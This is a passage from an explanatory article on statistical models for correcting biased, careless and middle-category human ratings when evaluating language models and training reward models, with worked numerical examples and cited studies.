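Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They used about 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as satisfactory. Their simulated users left feedback more often when dissatisfied, up to ten times as often on some topics. As a result, 26.2% of the feedback was positive, and reweighting by topic raised the estimated share of satisfactory responses to only 37.9%. When the chance of leaving feedback depended on the topic alone, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.2 percentage points.

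Their own method also uses rough assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond. It estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. But the assumptions suited the simulation. For example, the method assumed satisfied users typically respond 7% of the time, and the simulated rates averaged 7%. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond, the method corrected for a bias that didn't exist and was off by 12.5 points. So a model can correct for differences in who responds, but only as well as the developer can guess the size of those differences.

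Even a few dropped answers can matter when the outcome is rare. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) dropped "unsure" ratings of whether the dialogue model Sparrow had broken a rule. Suppose 5% of such ratings are "unsure" and 8% of the rest report a broken rule. The true rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 12.6%. The "unsure" cases may not have been typical, because raters often lacked the knowledge or context to check Sparrow's claims against the evidence.

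### How constant 3s shrink a difference

Low-effort ratings cause a different problem, because they look like real scores. The earlier example, in which constant 3s shrank a gap from 2 points to 1.6, follows a general rule. If a share s of raters always answers 3, a system's average becomes

observed average = (1 − s) × careful raters' average + s × 3.

The last term is the same for both systems, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one average from the other:

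observed difference = (1 − s) × true difference.

With s = 0.2, a true gap of 0.5 points becomes 0.4.

The number of ratings needed to detect a gap between two systems is proportional to (standard deviation / gap)². If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 points and the standard deviation stays the same, the developer needs (0.5 / 0.4)² ≈ 1.56 times as many ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, detecting a gap of 0.5 points 80% of the time takes about 63 ratings per system, and detecting a gap of 0.4 takes about 98.

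However, the spread may change. When careful raters average 3, the constant 3s reduce it, and the developer needs only 1.25 times as many ratings. If careful raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the factor reaches 1.56 when they average about 4.1.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in a trial don't take the treatment. *The distillation method* calls this "dilution". *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* advises planning a larger trial, because recovering the lost statistical power afterwards usually requires assumptions that nobody can verify.

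A developer who knows that s is 0.2 can divide the observed gap by 0.8 to recover 0.5. But this also divides the margin of error by 0.8, so the result is no more certain than before.

The correction also requires s to be the same for both systems. Suppose careful raters would give A an average of 4.2 and B an average of 4.0. A's answers are longer, so 30% of its raters click 3 without reading, compared with 10% of B's. A's observed average is then 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.84, and B's is 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.90. B scores higher even though careful raters would rate A higher, and collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

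### Models with thresholds

Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Suppose one system gets ten 3s and another gets six 2s and four 4s. The averages are 3.0 and 2.8. If the step from 3 to 4 is twice as big an improvement as the step from 2 to 3, a 4 should count as a 5, and the second system's average rises to 3.2, above the first system's. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely average such scores, and that more data can't fix the reversals this causes.

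Ordinal regression avoids assuming equal steps. It places each response on a continuous line of quality and divides the line with thresholds. As in the earlier example of noisy impressions, a rater clicks 3 if their impression falls between the thresholds on either side of 3. In a common version,

P(rating above k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − c_k)),

where q is the quality of the response and c_k is the threshold between k and the next score up. Suppose the four thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A response with a quality of 0 has a 73% chance of scoring above 2 and a 27% chance of scoring above 3, so its chance of getting exactly 3 is 46%. If its quality rises to 1, the chance of a 3 falls to 38% and the chance of a 4 or 5 rises from 27% to 50%. In practice, software works backwards and finds the qualities and thresholds that best explain the ratings.

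Researchers can add a term for who gave the rating. *Skewed Score* (2025) does this with simulated grades from 1 to 10, to estimate how much more harshly a judge model grades than a human expert. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, recommend for evaluating language models, works like the partial credit model described earlier but also gives every rater a severity:

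ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − d − a − t_k,

where d is the difficulty of the attribute, a is the rater's severity and t_k is the threshold for moving up to score k. A rater whose severity is 1 higher than average will score a response of quality 1 as an average rater would score one of quality 0. The model can separate harsh raters from bad responses only if raters share some responses or receive them at random. If one rater scores all of A's responses and another scores all of B's, it can't tell the two apart.

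The thresholds also show whether raters use the answers as ordered steps from less to more. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were largely out of order, so the intermediate answers didn't work as steps. The models still agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on violence, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the problem. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers until the thresholds are in order.

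Another extension allows for raters who favour the middle whatever they are rating. In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) explain how to add a term for each rater that raises or lowers their chance of giving a middle answer. A term of 1 multiplies the odds of a 3 by e, or about 2.7, which would raise the 46% chance in the example above to 70%. A 4 from a rater with this habit leads to a higher estimate of the response's quality than a 4 from another rater.

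All these models assume that a 3 stands for a quality between a 2 and a 4. *Middle alternatives revisited* points out that hidden "don't knows" break this assumption. If raters who can't read the database code give it a 3, ordinal regression will still pull its estimated quality towards the middle.

### Treating the middle as a separate decision

A response tree splits a rating into a series of decisions. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) gives an example in which the rater first decides whether to choose the middle score, 3. Raters who don't choose it then pick a low score (1 or 2) or a high score (4 or 5). Each decision has its own equation, so a rater's tendency to choose the middle can be unrelated to how good the response is.

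If the tree treats every 3 as a way of not answering, it removes the hidden don't knows but also discards the honest 3s. A middling response is then scored only by the few raters who gave it something other than a 3. The model in *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* instead sorts people into those who use the middle as a neutral answer and those who use it to avoid answering. But the same rater might use it both ways, giving an honest 3 to the stain advice and a "don't know" 3 to the database answer.

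Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025), in *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category*, therefore allow each 3 to arise in either way:

P(3) = P(skips judging) + P(judges) × P(3 if judged).

Suppose that 20% of the time a rater skips the judging and gives a 3, and that when they do judge the stain advice, they have a 30% chance of giving it a 3. The total chance of a 3 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so the chance that a 3 reflects a real judgment is 0.24 / 0.44, or 55%. For an excellent response that would get a 3 only 5% of the time when judged, that chance is 0.04 / 0.24, or 17%. The model therefore gives a 3 less weight when a real judgment would be unlikely to produce one, without needing to classify each rating as real or skipped.

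Nobody observes the skipping, so the model estimates it from the 3s that the thresholds don't explain. If careful raters consider a wide range of responses "moderately helpful", the model may wrongly count some of their 3s as skipped judgments. It also assumes that people who skip always choose the middle, so it won't detect a rater who clicks 4 every time.

The model needs a lot of data too. Tijmstra and Bolsinova tested it on simulated surveys in which at least 1,000 people answered 25 or 50 questions about a single trait. In a rating project, skipping is a habit of the rater, while quality is a property of the response being rated. Hundreds of scores from one rater give a fairly good picture of that person's habits, but three ratings of a response provide little information about its quality.

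*Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* examines how IRTrees can confuse what people think with a habit of choosing extreme answers when the answers are skewed, and predicts the same confusion with a habit of choosing the middle. Ratings of a good model's responses may have this problem because most of them are high.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Other models estimate how far to trust each rater. The best known, by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every response has one true score. For each rater, it uses a table showing how often they give each possible score to responses with a given true score. The software starts with a provisional score for each response, such as its most common rating, and uses these scores to fill in the tables. It then uses the tables to update the scores, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

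This also works for raters who always click 3. Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 3. A careful rater gives a 2 to 60% of responses that deserve a 2 and to 20% of those that deserve a 3. If that rater gives this response a 2, the odds become 3 to 1 that it deserves a 2. A second rater, who always clicks 3, doesn't change those odds, because they would have given a 3 either way. Averaging the two ratings would instead give 2.5.

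The developer can also add "cannot judge" to the tables as a sixth answer. If raters choose it more often for poor responses, the model can learn to treat that answer as weak evidence of a low score. The tables are large, however. A five-point scale needs 25 entries per rater, so 40 ratings from one rater would average fewer than two per entry.

GLAD, a simpler model, uses one ability for each rater and one difficulty for each response. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, it suits items that vary in difficulty, but it assumes that errors are symmetric. It therefore can't represent a rater whose mistakes all lean towards 3.

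Both models rely on raters making their mistakes independently. If most raters are misled by the same confident tone, or copy from the same chatbot, the software will estimate them to be reliable and the one expert who disagrees to be unreliable. Having experts rate some responses with known scores would help prevent this.

The assumption of one true score also fits poorly when judgments depend on values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in two human feedback datasets, including HelpSteer2. They found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and concluded that most reflected personal preferences rather than errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests using reliability models when agreement between judge models is low (a kappa below 0.4). But low agreement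 can also mean that people want different things, in which case a reliability model will rate those in the minority as less reliable.

### Training a reward model

When several people rate the same response, a reward model trained by regression learns to predict their average. Suppose two raters give a 1 to the answer about lying to a dying relative and two give it a 5. The training target is 3, the same as for a bland answer that gets four 3s, or a database answer that gets four 3s from people who didn't understand it.

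Training on the full distribution of ratings preserves the difference between a response that divides raters and one that they agree is middling. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on HelpSteer2 to predict a single score, and another to predict the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. They were about equally good at picking the response that raters preferred (67% to 68% for the single-score models and 66% for the distribution model, on 500 held-out examples).

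The distribution model was better at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it scored 0.65, while the single-score models scored 0.48 to 0.49. The single-score models could signal disagreement only by giving two responses similar rewards, which they should also do when raters agree that the responses are equally good. But even the full distribution can't distinguish four carefully chosen 3s from four careless ones.

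Reward models can also use thresholds. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on what users wrote after receiving a response. A language model sorted these messages into five grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and put unclear cases in the neutral middle grade. In a preliminary sample, about 82% of messages expressed no explicit feedback, mostly because the user had moved on to a new request. The middle grade therefore mainly marked missing feedback, and the researchers moved about 12,000 of its cases to the positive side and excluded the rest.

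They then trained the model to answer three yes-or-no questions about the four remaining grades, and added up the probabilities:

reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20, the reward is 2.85. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better response, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. They didn't train a version that kept the neutral cases, so we don't know how much excluding them helped. They also left neutral cases out of their test of user satisfaction, so that test doesn't show how the model scores a middling response.

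Training on comparisons can push scores away from the middle. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating, and training increases the chance that the preferred response gets the higher rating. Equal ratings don't count as a success, so training moves the preferred response's rating towards the top of the scale and the other's towards the bottom, even if both responses are mediocre.

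To counter this, the researchers labelled some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to keep its probabilities in the matching part of the scale. Across four model sizes, this raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. With RewardBench included, average accuracy fell slightly for three of the four sizes. These benchmarks mostly test whether the model ranks responses correctly, so scoring mediocre responses more accurately would barely change the results.

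For don't-know answers, the simplest approach is masking, which leaves an unrated attribute out of the training error:

error = sum of squared errors on rated attributes / number of rated attributes.

Suppose a rater gives the database answer a 3 for helpfulness and a 4 for clarity, but can't judge its correctness. Masking trains the model on those two scores and ignores correctness. If the developer instead entered a 3 for correctness, and the model had rightly predicted 1.5, training would push its prediction up toward 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses such a mask to combine datasets that cover different attributes. It divides by the number of rated attributes, as in the formula above, so a response's only score counts as much as all five scores on another response combined.

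Masking has the same weakness as dropping answers from an average. If raters mostly decline to judge difficult code, the reward model learns about correctness mainly from easy code and has to extrapolate to difficult code. Counting a missing answer as a bad rating isn't safe either. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users copying responses they like. They often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it, so a reward model that counted "not copied" as "bad" would learn to give conversation lower scores.

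A developer could instead train the reward model to predict, alongside the usual scores, how likely raters are to press "cannot judge", and then send responses with a high probability to an expert. None of these studies tested this, or used the same ratings to compare masking with entering a 3.
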